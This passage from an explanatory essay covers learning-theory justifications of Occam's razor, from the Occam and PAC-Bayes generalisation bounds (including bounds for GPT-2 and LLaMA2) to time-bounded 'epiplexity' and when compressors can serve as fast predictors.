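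Theorem 3 also applies only to log loss. If the score is instead the number of wrong guesses, with no credit for expressing uncertainty, Putnam's recipe applied to M^q produces a sequence on which the learner guesses every bit wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. Both of these predictors are very simple and hold almost no information about the data, so the bound fails. Under log loss they would have no advantage, because a predictor that is certain and wrong even once incurs infinite loss. The sequence is not computable, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt it would arise naturally. They leave a theorem for other scoring rules to future work.

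### Whether real data are simple

A comparative guarantee is of little practical use if nothing can predict the data. The best-known No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, shows that every learner gets 50% of unseen yes-or-no questions right when averaged over all possible labellings of the data. Nearly all of those labellings are incompressible, so the average is almost entirely over data that contain no pattern. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data tend to have low complexity and that neural networks are biased towards low complexity too.

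Goldblum and colleagues prove a version that makes this explicit. If the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier can save many more bits on them than its own description takes up. For example, on a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier that compresses to 10,000 bits can save only about a hundredth of a bit per label, however it was trained. To show that real data are different, they trained networks on tables of data and on two standard collections of small images, and used each network to encode the correct labels. For most of the tables and both image collections, the encoded labels and the compressed network together took up far less space than a plain list of the labels, which would almost never happen if the labels were random.

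Other experiments tested the networks themselves. One turned rows from tables on subjects such as airline delays into small images, with one pixel for each column, and trained an image-recognition network on them. The network was designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related. In these images they are not, but it still generalised well. Another experiment generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, and measured how probable each sequence was under the language model GPT-3. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave the simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller versions did.

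GPT-3 may have learned this preference from the human text it was trained on, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 with random weights. They had it generate binary strings of length ten, and measured each string's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Simple strings were exponentially more common than complex ones, and training strengthened the effect. This is better evidence of a bias that does not come from data, although repetition is only one kind of simplicity. They also point out that Transformers do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot carry out many short algorithms that would generalise well.

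These results rule out the idea that real labels are like random ones. They give weaker support to the idea that real data are simple in a universal sense, because people chose the programming languages, formulas and networks used to measure simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues accept the findings and ask what the complexity is low relative to, and why we should expect it to be low. If the answer is that such models have worked well so far, it has the same problem as the learner who has seen a hundred straight lines in a row.

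## Proofs that short descriptions limit error on new data

Statistical learning theorists assume only that the training examples and all future examples are independent draws from the same unknown source, and they leave aside why data should be simple. Under this assumption, a short description puts a numerical limit on a learner's error, whereas the theorems about Solomonoff induction only compare one predictor with another. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) lists questions that any appeal to Occam's razor has to answer, including how much data a learner needs before a simple hypothesis will probably predict what comes next. One theorem gives a formula for that amount, and Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* credits it to a 1987 paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth.

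### The Occam bound

If a rule for sorting email into spam and ordinary mail gets a fraction ε of new messages wrong, it sorts one random message correctly with probability 1 − ε, and m independent messages with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). A rule with an error rate of 7% therefore has a probability below e^(−700) of sorting 10,000 training messages without a mistake. But a learner chooses among many rules, and if there are enough of them, some bad ones will sort every training message correctly by luck.

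Short descriptions limit how many rules there are. At most 2^L rules have a description of L bits, so the probability that any of them has an error rate above ε and still fits all m examples is at most 2^L × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the Occam bound. With confidence 1 − δ, every rule of L bits that fits all m examples satisfies

error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

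With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound for a rule with a 1,000-bit description is (693 + 3)/10,000, or about 7%. For a 50,000-bit description, the bound is (34,657 + 3)/10,000, or about 347%, which is vacuous because no rule can be wrong more than 100% of the time.

Replacing (1 − ε)^m with e^(−εm) makes the formula simpler but slightly looser. Without that step, the error bound for a 50,000-bit description is 97%, which is still useless because a coin flip is wrong only half the time. The exact bound drops below 50% only when L is less than m − log₂(1/δ), which here means a description of at most 9,995 bits. A plain list of the 10,000 training labels takes 10,000 bits. In this setting, the theorem therefore guarantees better-than-chance generalisation exactly when the rule is at least five bits shorter than the list of labels it reproduces.

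The descriptions can differ in length. If they form a prefix-free code, each rule h can be given a share δ × 2^−L(h) of the total failure probability, where L(h) is the length of its description in bits. By Kraft's inequality, these shares add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies an error bound that depends on its description length, so the learner can pick any rule after seeing the data. Learning theorists call such guarantees "probably approximately correct" (PAC), a name that *Sharpening Occam's Razor* attributes to Dana Angluin. "Probably" is there because the sample may be unrepresentative, and "approximately" because some error can remain.

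The code has to be fixed before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise a learner could memorise the 10,000 labels, mark every other message as spam, and assign this rule a one-bit codeword. The formula would then give an error bound below 0.04%, which is absurd. The proof fails because the learner could have assigned the short codeword to a rule that memorised any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of labels.

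### Whether the bound supports Occam's razor

The proof uses the length L only to limit the number of competing rules, not as a measure of simplicity. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl making this point in 1978. Pearl had derived similar guarantees for hypotheses with short descriptions, and remarked that any other set of the same size would have given identical results. In an example from *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, a learner given n data points considers only programs whose serial numbers are primes up to n. When n is large, most of these programs have very large serial numbers and are therefore long, but the guarantee holds because there are few of them. A random set of equally sparse serial numbers would work just as well.

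Herrmann uses this as an objection in the 2020 journal version of *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*. He proves a very similar theorem which, interpreted in the same way, would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor" that prefers complex hypotheses. For instance, suppose we pick 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules at random, before seeing any data, from those whose shortest programs are a million bits long. We can number them using 1,000 bits each. If one of these rules fits all 10,000 examples, it has the same 7% bound as a rule with a 1,000-bit program.

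Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann omits key elements of the algorithms in the original theorem, and that these elements rule out any Anti-Occam counterpart. The original theorem does require more than the counting argument above; Sterkenburg notes that the algorithm must also run efficiently. But Keinath-Esmail and Louis regard Occam algorithms as a pragmatic basis for practical learning, and do not claim that the theorem makes simple hypotheses more likely to be true. Herrmann is right about the counting argument, because the numbering of the million-bit rules is a code in which those rules are short, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer a programming language to that numbering.

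Sterkenburg accepts this point about individual hypotheses and looks for simplicity in classes of hypotheses instead. A class shatters a set of examples if, for every possible way of labelling them, it contains a hypothesis that produces those labels. The size of the largest set it can shatter is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three, because they can separate three points in every possible way if the points are not in a row, but can do this for no set of four points. A class of 2^L rules can shatter at most L examples, so a short code guarantees a low VC dimension. Having few parameters does not guarantee this, since the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter α and an infinite VC dimension.

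According to the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory, a learner can be guaranteed to find nearly the best hypothesis in a class, whatever source the examples come from, if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to that dimension. Sterkenburg uses the theorem to make a means-ends argument that anyone who wants such a guarantee has to express their background knowledge as a simple class. The argument does not assume that the truth is simple. It also does not depend on the language used to describe the hypotheses, because the simplicity of a class is measured by the labellings it can produce.

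The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected that these theorems don't indicate which small class to choose. Sterkenburg agrees that no theorem can justify the choice from scratch, but replies that learners always start with some beliefs, and that the guarantee helps them proceed from those beliefs. Sterkenburg's 2026 sequel of the same title extends the argument to regularisation, the practice of accepting a worse fit in return for a simpler model. It also stresses that when training errors reliably indicate true errors, a learner can probably tell if it has chosen a bad class. This is a good reason to prefer small classes, but it doesn't support the older idea that the simplest hypothesis is the most likely.

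### Codes for a distribution over models

Most useful models do not fit their training data perfectly. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a version of the bound that allows for this. It replaces the code with a prior P, which gives each hypothesis a weight before the data arrive. With confidence 1 − δ,

true loss ≤ training loss + Δ √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2m),

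where Δ is the difference between the worst and best possible loss. A code of L bits corresponds to a prior weight of 2^−L. For a 1,000-bit rule tested on 10,000 examples, the square root comes to 0.19, so the generalisation gap is at most 19 percentage points. Allowing mistakes makes the guarantee considerably weaker than the 7% for a perfect fit.

Describing a single network exactly can waste bits, because small changes to its weights often make no difference. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this waste by describing a distribution Q over networks. In place of the code length of one network, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior π,

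KL(Q‖π) = Σ Q(h) log₂ (Q(h)/π(h)).

If Q puts all its weight on one network, this is that network's code length, log₂ 1/π(h). Yang and colleagues use an argument known as bits-back to explain that, in general, it is the average net number of bits needed to send a random network drawn from Q.

Suppose that one weight can take 1,024 values, all equally likely under the prior, and that any of 64 neighbouring values works equally well. Naming one value takes ten bits, but the sender can use six bits from another message to choose among the 64. The receiver decodes the value and the labels, repeats the training to find the 64 acceptable values, and recovers the six bits from the sender's choice. The net description length is four bits, or log₂(1024/64), which equals the divergence. A network that works with imprecise weights therefore has a shorter description than one that needs precise weights.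 The guarantee now covers the average loss of networks drawn from Q.

### From small image classifiers to language models

Older guarantees are of little use for modern networks. The VC dimension of a neural network is usually at least its number of parameters, so a guarantee based only on VC dimension is vacuous unless there are as many training examples as parameters. Networks are also flexible enough to fit random labels. Weight settings that fit the training data equally well can differ in how well they predict new data, and a bound that treats them all alike cannot explain why training tends to find ones that predict well.

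In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) chose Q, a distribution over network weights, to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound itself. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks with millions of parameters and at least ten times fewer training examples, the first such numerical bounds they knew of. Because they compressed a distribution over weights, the guarantee covers a network that draws its weights at random from Q. They also tested leading bounds of another type on ordinarily trained networks and found those bounds vacuous.

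Language models raise two further difficulties. They predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the tokens in a document depend on one another, so Lotfi and colleagues treated whole documents as the independent examples in their 2023 paper. Log loss also has no upper limit, so they mixed each prediction with a small share α of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α at 1%, the loss on any token is at most about 22 bits.

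The main problem was the size of the model. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a Transformer with 124 million parameters, on about nine billion tokens of text from web pages. Their method, SubLoRA, starts from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short seed. Training then adjusts a list of numbers much shorter than the full list of weights, and a fixed recipe expands these numbers into changes to the weight matrices. To describe the trained model, they rounded the numbers to a few levels and compressed them with arithmetic coding. The table compares the resulting bounds with the loss on held-out text, both in bits per token.

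| Method of compression | Bound | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Its weight-matrix changes (LoRA) alone | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Its shorter list of numbers alone | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| No compression during training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The bound for SubLoRA is well below the loss from random guessing, so it proves that the compressed model learned something that applies to new documents. The result is still modest, because the bound on the error rate of the model's top guess is 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing, and the model often writes ungrammatical text. The ordinary model predicts far better but has no useful guarantee.

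Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, tightened the bound by counting tokens instead of documents as data points. Their proof uses Azuma's inequality, which does not require independent examples. For each token, the proof compares the actual loss with the expected loss if the source drew that token again after the same context. Given the preceding text, each difference has an expected value of zero, so the differences tend to cancel out over billions of tokens. The bound divides the length of the model's description by the number of data points, so counting tokens allows a much longer description.

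Lotfi and colleagues then no longer needed to compress models drastically during training. Instead, they rounded the weights of publicly available models to a few levels after training. For GPT-2 small, the bound was 7.61 bits per token. This is well above the loss of 4.35 bits on held-out text for the uncompressed model of the same design in the 2023 paper, but the rounded model still writes good text. They also tested versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with about two bits per weight on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, where guessing gives a loss of 14.97 bits per token. The bound was 4.28 bits for the seven-billion-parameter model and 6.39 bits for the 70-billion-parameter model.

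The larger model has a lower training loss but a worse bound, because its description is about ten times as long. At two bits per weight, the description takes 140 billion bits, or 0.12 bits per token of data, compared with 0.012 for the smaller model. The penalty in the bound grows with the square root of this figure, so it is roughly three times as large for the larger model.

To check that these bounds reflect more than word frequencies, Lotfi and colleagues calculated the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which use a table to predict each token from the few before it. The best chain used one preceding token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. With four preceding tokens, the table grew so large that the bound rose to 22.4 bits, while GPT-2, also limited to four preceding tokens, had a bound of 7.9 bits. The network evidently represents the effect of context more compactly than a table of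 every combination does.

The move to tokens also changes the guarantee to cover new continuations of contexts that occurred in the dataset, not entirely new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues point out that many continuations are possible after most contexts, so a model cannot do well by remembering the one that happened to occur. They also estimated the quantity that their guarantee bounds, using GPT-2 models of different sizes, and found that it correlated at 97.9% with accuracy on other language tasks. This is encouraging, but they compared only a handful of models, and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate well across them.

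In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied how the bound changes when the dataset grows with the model. For a given computing budget, the best results come from training on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, with a fixed number of bits per weight, the description length per token is the same for models of any size. They tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, rounding each weight to four bits. Their new inequality accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. When the loss varies little, the penalty scales with the description length per token rather than with its square root, which is much larger.

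In Finzi and colleagues' worked example, with three bits per weight, the gap between the bound and the training loss is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is around two nats, so the bound comes to 3.8, and a bound is vacuous only at about 11. For the Pythia models, both the bound and the measured loss improved with size. The largest term in the gap, about 1.5 nats at four bits per weight, stayed constant. The gap narrowed because two smaller terms shrank, as larger models lost less accuracy when rounded and their losses varied less from token to token. Finzi and colleagues also derived a version of the bound that measures the length of the model's description by its prequential regret. This version is looser for models of this size but improves faster as they grow.

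### A small gap does not guarantee a small error

All these bounds add a penalty to the training loss. The theorems limit the penalty, but none ensures that the training loss will be low, so researchers have to measure it. Herrmann's objection illustrates this. A random set of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ complicated rules has an excellent guarantee against overfitting, but if the rules label messages as if by coin flips, the chance that any of them matches 10,000 given labels is at most 2⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰. The learner will almost certainly end up with a rule that fits those labels badly, and the guarantee implies that the rule will do badly on new mail too.

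Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that learning theory can provably prevent overfitting or underfitting, but not both. In their example with 19 numbers, the class of straight lines and the alternative class of cubics have equally good guarantees, yet each underfits most samples from the function in the other class. A class containing every function would not underfit, but the function that fits may then have such a long description in the chosen code that the bound is vacuous. The No Free Lunch theorems imply that only a bias that suits the data can avoid this problem. When a compressed language model has a low training loss, the bound gives a guarantee about new text, but it does not explain why so short a description could fit human writing so well.

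### True bounds and the causes of generalisation

A bound can also be true and tight without explaining why a model generalises. Suppose someone tests a finished network on 10,000 new examples. Because the network was fixed before these examples arrived, it needs no description relative to them, and one can set P(h) to 1 in the general formula. The gap between its true error rate and its test error rate is then at most 1.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This bound holds for every network, whether it compressed or memorised its training data, so it cannot explain any difference in how well the two kinds generalise.

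The results for GPT-2 raise a similar doubt about compression bounds. The bound of 12.12 bits is for a model that SubLoRA forced to be compressible, while the ordinary model generalises much better even though its bound of 70.76 is vacuous. Ordinary training may still favour networks with short descriptions that nobody has found, since every known code gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. But the theorem doesn't require this, because it shows only that a short description is sufficient for a small gap. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from training curves indicates that the trained models have low complexity but doesn't explain why.

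In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures of complexity, some from proven bounds and some from earlier experiments. They trained more than 10,000 image-recognition networks, systematically varying the training settings, and checked whether each measure changed along with generalisation. They did this to separate potential causes from mere correlations. Some measures looked promising, but others failed surprisingly badly.

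Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that part of this failure is unavoidable. They ask whether a bound that uses only the training set, the hypothesis the learner chose and the class it chose from can be close to the true error for every learner and every source of data. Their setting is overparameterised, which roughly means that the class can fit the training data in many different ways. They show that if the class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, any such bound must be off by about 1/8 or more in a large share of cases.

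To see why, suppose the class can shatter d examples, their true labels are random, and the learner is trained on half of them. One learner always returns the same hypothesis, which happens to be correct, so its error is zero. Another picks at random among the hypotheses that fit the training half. It gets about half of the remaining labels wrong, for a total error of about 1/4. In both cases the estimate is computed only from the training data and a hypothesis that fits them perfectly, which don't show which learner produced the hypothesis. An estimate of 1/8 is off by about 1/8 in both cases, and any other estimate is further off in one of them.

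Giving an estimator a description of the learning algorithm helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm learns some kinds of data well in this setting, then under certain conditions no estimate of its error can be accurate for all kinds. They illustrate this with linear functions that have 11 possible outputs, where any two functions disagree on 10/11 of the inputs. An algorithm biased towards some of these functions therefore has an error of either zero or about 91%. For some kinds of data, even an estimator with a complete description of the algorithm has a more than 40% chance of missing the true error by 45 percentage points or more.

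The bounds for language models remain valid upper limits, but these theorems show that such limits must be loose for many combinations of learner and data. The Occam bound can also be loose, since a perfectly accurate rule with a 50,000-bit description still has an error bound of 97% after 10,000 examples. Gastpar and colleagues say that researchers can reasonably disagree about which published bounds their results cover and whether a bound needs to be tight everywhere. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound for overparameterised models state either the sources of data for which it is tight or the restrictions it places on the learning algorithm. For a compression bound, the first option means specifying the sources for which accurate models have short descriptions in the chosen code, which requires an assumption about the data beyond independent sampling.

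## Proofs about learners with limited computing time

A short description of the data doesn't help a learner that cannot find it. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a billion bits. The generator's code and the seed together describe the output completely, so the output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few thousand bits. Solomonoff induction would therefore make at most a few thousand wrong predictions, while a practical learner would get about half of the billion bits wrong.

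This failure follows from the definition of a pseudorandom generator, whose output no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites Andrew Yao's 1982 result that this definition is equivalent to requiring that no polynomial-time algorithm can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance.

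Anyone who has the seed can regenerate the output quickly, while someone without it may have to search through 2²⁵⁶ seeds. A version of Kolmogorov complexity that counts only fast programs would still assign the output a few thousand bits, because the program that contains the seed is fast. Finzi and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the description length of a source of data instead of a single string. The program then has to work for whichever seed the source uses, so nobody can write the seed into it in advance.

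### The shortest description within a time limit

Let X be the random output of a source, which in machine learning is usually a whole dataset. For a time limit T, consider every program P that can do two things within T steps: compute the probability P(x) of any given x, and generate random samples with those probabilities. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the source's possible outputs. This is the two-part code of MDL with a time limit. Finzi and colleagues call the length of P* the epiplexity of the data (short for "epistemic complexity") and the second term, for P*, the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with this much time can use. Time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

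| Source | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | a few bits | a few bits |
| n truly random bits | a few bits | about n bits |
| n bits from a pseudorandom generator | a few bits | about n bits |

Pseudorandom bits belong with truly random ones because a fast model can save only about a bit on them on average. Suppose a fast model often saved ten bits or more on a generator's n-bit output. It would have to give those outputs a probability of at least 2^−(n−10). Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ strings can have one that high, and a truly random string has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of being one of them. If the generator's outputs were among them much more often, checking the model's probability would be a fast test for telling its outputs from truly random strings, which the definition of pseudorandomness rules out. The same argument,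 applied to every possible saving, limits the average to about a bit.

A fast program can imitate the generator perfectly by choosing a random seed and running the generator on it. That program does not qualify as a model here, because to compute the probability of a given string, it would have to work out which seeds produce that string.

An older measure, sophistication, separates structure from noise in a single string without any time limit. It is hard to apply because a theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that no one can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant, typically a few thousand bits at most. Simply adding a time limit makes the measure trivial, because an all-purpose interpreter with a timeout can then serve as the "structure" of every string, with everything specific to the string left in the data part.

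### Information from computation

Finzi and colleagues use their definition to explain three apparent paradoxes, which are statements that have mathematical support but seem to conflict with how machine learning works. The first is that deterministic processes cannot create information. Applying a fixed function to data cannot increase its Shannon entropy, which is the lowest average log loss any predictor can achieve on the source. It can increase Kolmogorov complexity only by about the length of the function's program. Yet AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started with little more than the rules and ended with megabytes of weights that encode superhuman play.

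The statement is false with a time limit. The generator in the example raises time-bounded entropy from about 256 bits to about a billion, but all of the increase is noise. Finzi and colleagues looked for new structure in elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells containing 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 rules, so each takes eight bits to specify. They trained Transformers to take a starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

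Rules 15, 30 and 54 are equally short, but the data they produce contain very different amounts for a model to learn. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern that the models learned quickly, so its data had little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy. The models made no progress on rule 30, so its data had high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide. The models kept improving on it as training continued, and its estimated epiplexity was high.

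### Information and the order of data

The second paradox is that language models predict English text better from left to right than from right to left, even though the information in a pair of items does not depend on which comes first. Shannon entropy satisfies H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y), and Kolmogorov complexity obeys a similar rule.

Cryptography offers a more extreme case. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given its output for a random input, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Multiplication of two large primes is a familiar candidate. A model that reads the primes first can multiply them and predict the product with certainty, but reading the product first gives it little help in predicting the primes, even though no other primes have that product. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a one-way function that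 matches inputs and outputs one to one, the total time-bounded entropy in the two orders differs by more than any fixed multiple of log n.

The researchers also compared two ways of writing down chess games from Lichess. One format listed the moves and then the final position, which the moves determine. The other gave the final position first, so a model had to infer how the players could have reached it. With enough computing power, the position-first data had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. The researchers then trained both models further on new tasks. The position-first model had compressed its original training data less well, but had learned more that was useful for the new tasks. It solved chess puzzles about as well as the other model and was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

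### How a model can contain more structure than its source

The third paradox starts from the fact that no predictor has a lower expected log loss than the source's true probabilities. It seems to follow that a model can at best copy the process that generated its data. But generating data and predicting them can require different programs. Finzi and colleagues give an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. To predict the culprit's name at the end of a murder mystery, a reader has to reason from the clues, whereas the author may have chosen the culprit first and invented the clues afterwards.

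One experiment reproduced this situation with sequences built from eight distinct symbols. Each sequence came from its own table, which gave the probability of each next symbol after each current one. A model saw the table with the entries for some symbols removed, then had to predict 512 symbols generated from the full table. Generating the sequence only requires reading the table and drawing symbols, but predicting it well also requires estimating the missing entries from the symbols so far. The models' final loss matched that of a predictor that reads the remaining entries and estimates the missing ones. Estimated epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the models saw all of it or none.

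A model can also acquire extra structure by learning shortcuts. The shortest program for predicting rule 54 applies the rule repeatedly, which takes many steps. A model without enough time for this can instead learn the moving patterns and what happens when they collide. These facts take more bits to state but less time to apply. As the computing budget grew, estimated epiplexity rose at first, because models could learn more of these patterns. It fell abruptly when the budget became large enough for models that work through the intermediate rows one by one. The best explanation of the same data was therefore longer at a moderate budget than at a large one.

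Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictive program can be than the program that generated the data. They have not proved this, and their clearest examples are small artificial data sources. They expect more computing power to reveal more structure in natural data, because simulating the physics behind a photograph or a conversation would take far more computing power than is realistically available.

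### How to estimate epiplexity

No one can search through all programs, so researchers use neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained one. The simplest estimate is the regret of a prequential code, which is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. The area is near zero for noise, because the loss never falls, and small for simple patterns, because the loss falls at once. The area is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

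This estimate is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper limit on a description length from another, and the difference need not be an upper limit on anything. A program of the estimated length is also not guaranteed to run within the time limit. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an explicit code that avoids both problems.

In their method, the sender and the receiver start with identical untrained copies of a "student" model. The sender also trains a "teacher" model on the real data. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of possible training texts, using random numbers that both sides share. The sender picks one so that the chosen texts follow the teacher's probabilities, and sends only its number. This takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, so few bits are needed when the two models nearly agree.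 The receiver regenerates the chosen text, and both sides train their copy of the student on it. By the end, the receiver has the trained student without receiving the teacher or the real data.

If the real data are noise, the teacher learns nothing that the student lacks, so the messages stay short, whereas a prequential code would have to transmit all of the noise. Sending a model with the teacher-student code could take the sender an impractically long time, but researchers can calculate the code's length without sending anything.

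Finzi and colleagues found that the prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the requential one, though the two usually ranked datasets similarly. Using requential coding with the same computing budget for each kind of data, they estimated that web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random to the models. The ranking fits the observation that training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images, but three kinds of data are too few to establish a general rule.

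### Choosing training data by epiplexity

If models reuse what they learn, training data with more learnable structure should prepare them better for new tasks. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training five models with 124 million parameters, each on one of the five largest parts of the Pile, a collection of text from varied sources. The estimated epiplexity of each part correlated at 0.88 with the model's average accuracy on seven language tasks. This is suggestive, but with only five models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Web pages, scientific papers and computer code also differ in many other ways that could affect the results.

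The standard estimates are awkward for choosing data during training because, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out, neither gives a signal for each batch that takes little compute. Su and colleagues therefore fitted curves to the losses so far, forecast which sources would add the most epiplexity, and sampled more from those. They compared this method, EpiSelect, with sampling in proportion to source size and with Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), an earlier method that favours sources whose loss is falling quickly. Finzi and colleagues had already found that ADO selects data with higher epiplexity, although its designers did not intend this. All models trained on 15 billion tokens from the Common Pile, a collection of 30 text sources. The table gives average accuracy on ten tasks over three training runs.

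| Method | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| ADO | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| EpiSelect | 39.5% | 43.3% |

The smaller models trained with EpiSelect and ADO did about equally well, given the variation between runs. For the larger models, EpiSelect beat ADO by half a percentage point and proportional sampling by 1.1 points. These gains are real but small, and because EpiSelect and ADO both favour falling losses, comparing them is not a strong test of epiplexity in particular.

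The same researchers also trained a text generator, rewarding it when its output increased the epiplexity of another model's training data. Training on this synthetic text raised GPT-2's average score on a set of language tasks from 73.9 to 76.7 after fine-tuning. But text from a generator without this training raised the score to 76.0, so most of the improvement did not depend on epiplexity. Both kinds of synthetic text also made GPT-2 worse at predicting ordinary web text. Su and colleagues treat the result as preliminary and note that all their experiments used small models and an approximate measure of epiplexity.

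### When a good compressor is a good predictor

Time limits also affect the link between compression and prediction. A code that encodes a complete message x in ℓ(x) bits implicitly assigns it the probability 2^−ℓ(x). To predict the next symbol, a program would have to add up these probabilities over every possible continuation of the message, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length.

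*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that a shortcut exists if the compressor is monotone, meaning that when one message comes before another in dictionary order, so does its codeword. Arithmetic coding is monotone because it arranges message intervals in dictionary order.

Their theorem compares average performance on complete messages from a source with entropy H. A fast predictor with an expected total log loss of at most H + δ can be turned into a fast order-preserving compressor with an average length of at most H + δ + 2 bits. Conversely, a fast order-preserving compressor with an average length of at most H + δ bits can be turned into a fast predictor with an expected total log loss of at most H + δ. The two extra bits are the overhead of arithmetic coding, and some overhead is unavoidable because codewords have a whole number of bits.

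The four-symbol source from the AABA example shows how dictionary order makes forecasting possible. Codes for messages that begin with AA lie between 0 and 1/4, and codes for those that begin with AAB lie between 1/8 and 3/16. The second interval is a quarter as wide as the first, so the probability of B after AA is 1/4. Dictionary order keeps messages with the same beginning together, so a program can find the ends of each interval by binary search, halving the range at each step, without listing the messages inside it.

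The order of a file's bits can make the file much harder for a fast program to predict than to compress. Suppose each file consists of 2,000 bits from a pseudorandom generator followed by the 1,000-bit seed that produced them. A compressor can keep only the seed, and the decompressor can run the generator to restore the rest. Both programs are fast, and 1,000 bits is the lowest average length possible. But a next-bit predictor must predict the generator's output before it sees the seed. A fast predictor cannot do this, so it loses about 2,000 bits on the output. In general, Mazor and colleagues prove that for long enough seeds of n bits, every fast predictor's expected loss exceeds the entropy by at least almost n bits. If the seed came first, a predictor could lose 1,000 bits on the seed and then calculate everything after it.

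This counterexample depends on pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do. The exact condition is slightly weaker and requires only infinitely-often one-way functions, which are hard to reverse for infinitely many input lengths, though perhaps not for all large ones. If such functions exist, some sources have perfect fast compressors but no good fast predictors. If they do not exist, any fast compressor for a source can be turned into a predictor that is almost as good, whether or not the compressor preserves order. Order preservation is therefore necessary exactly when infinitely-often one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but cryptographers widely assume that even ordinary one-way functions exist. A proof of that assumption would also show that P ≠ NP.

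If they are right, the claim that any good compressor is a good predictor is false for programs with limited time. It remains true for order-preserving compressors and for learners with unlimited time, which can add up all the continuations. Mazor and colleagues suggest this explains why language models make excellent compressors while predictors built from ordinary compressors have been poor. It may be part of the reason, but they acknowledge that ordinary compressors also use far less computing power than language models. Nobody has shown that natural text hides its structure the way the seed example does.

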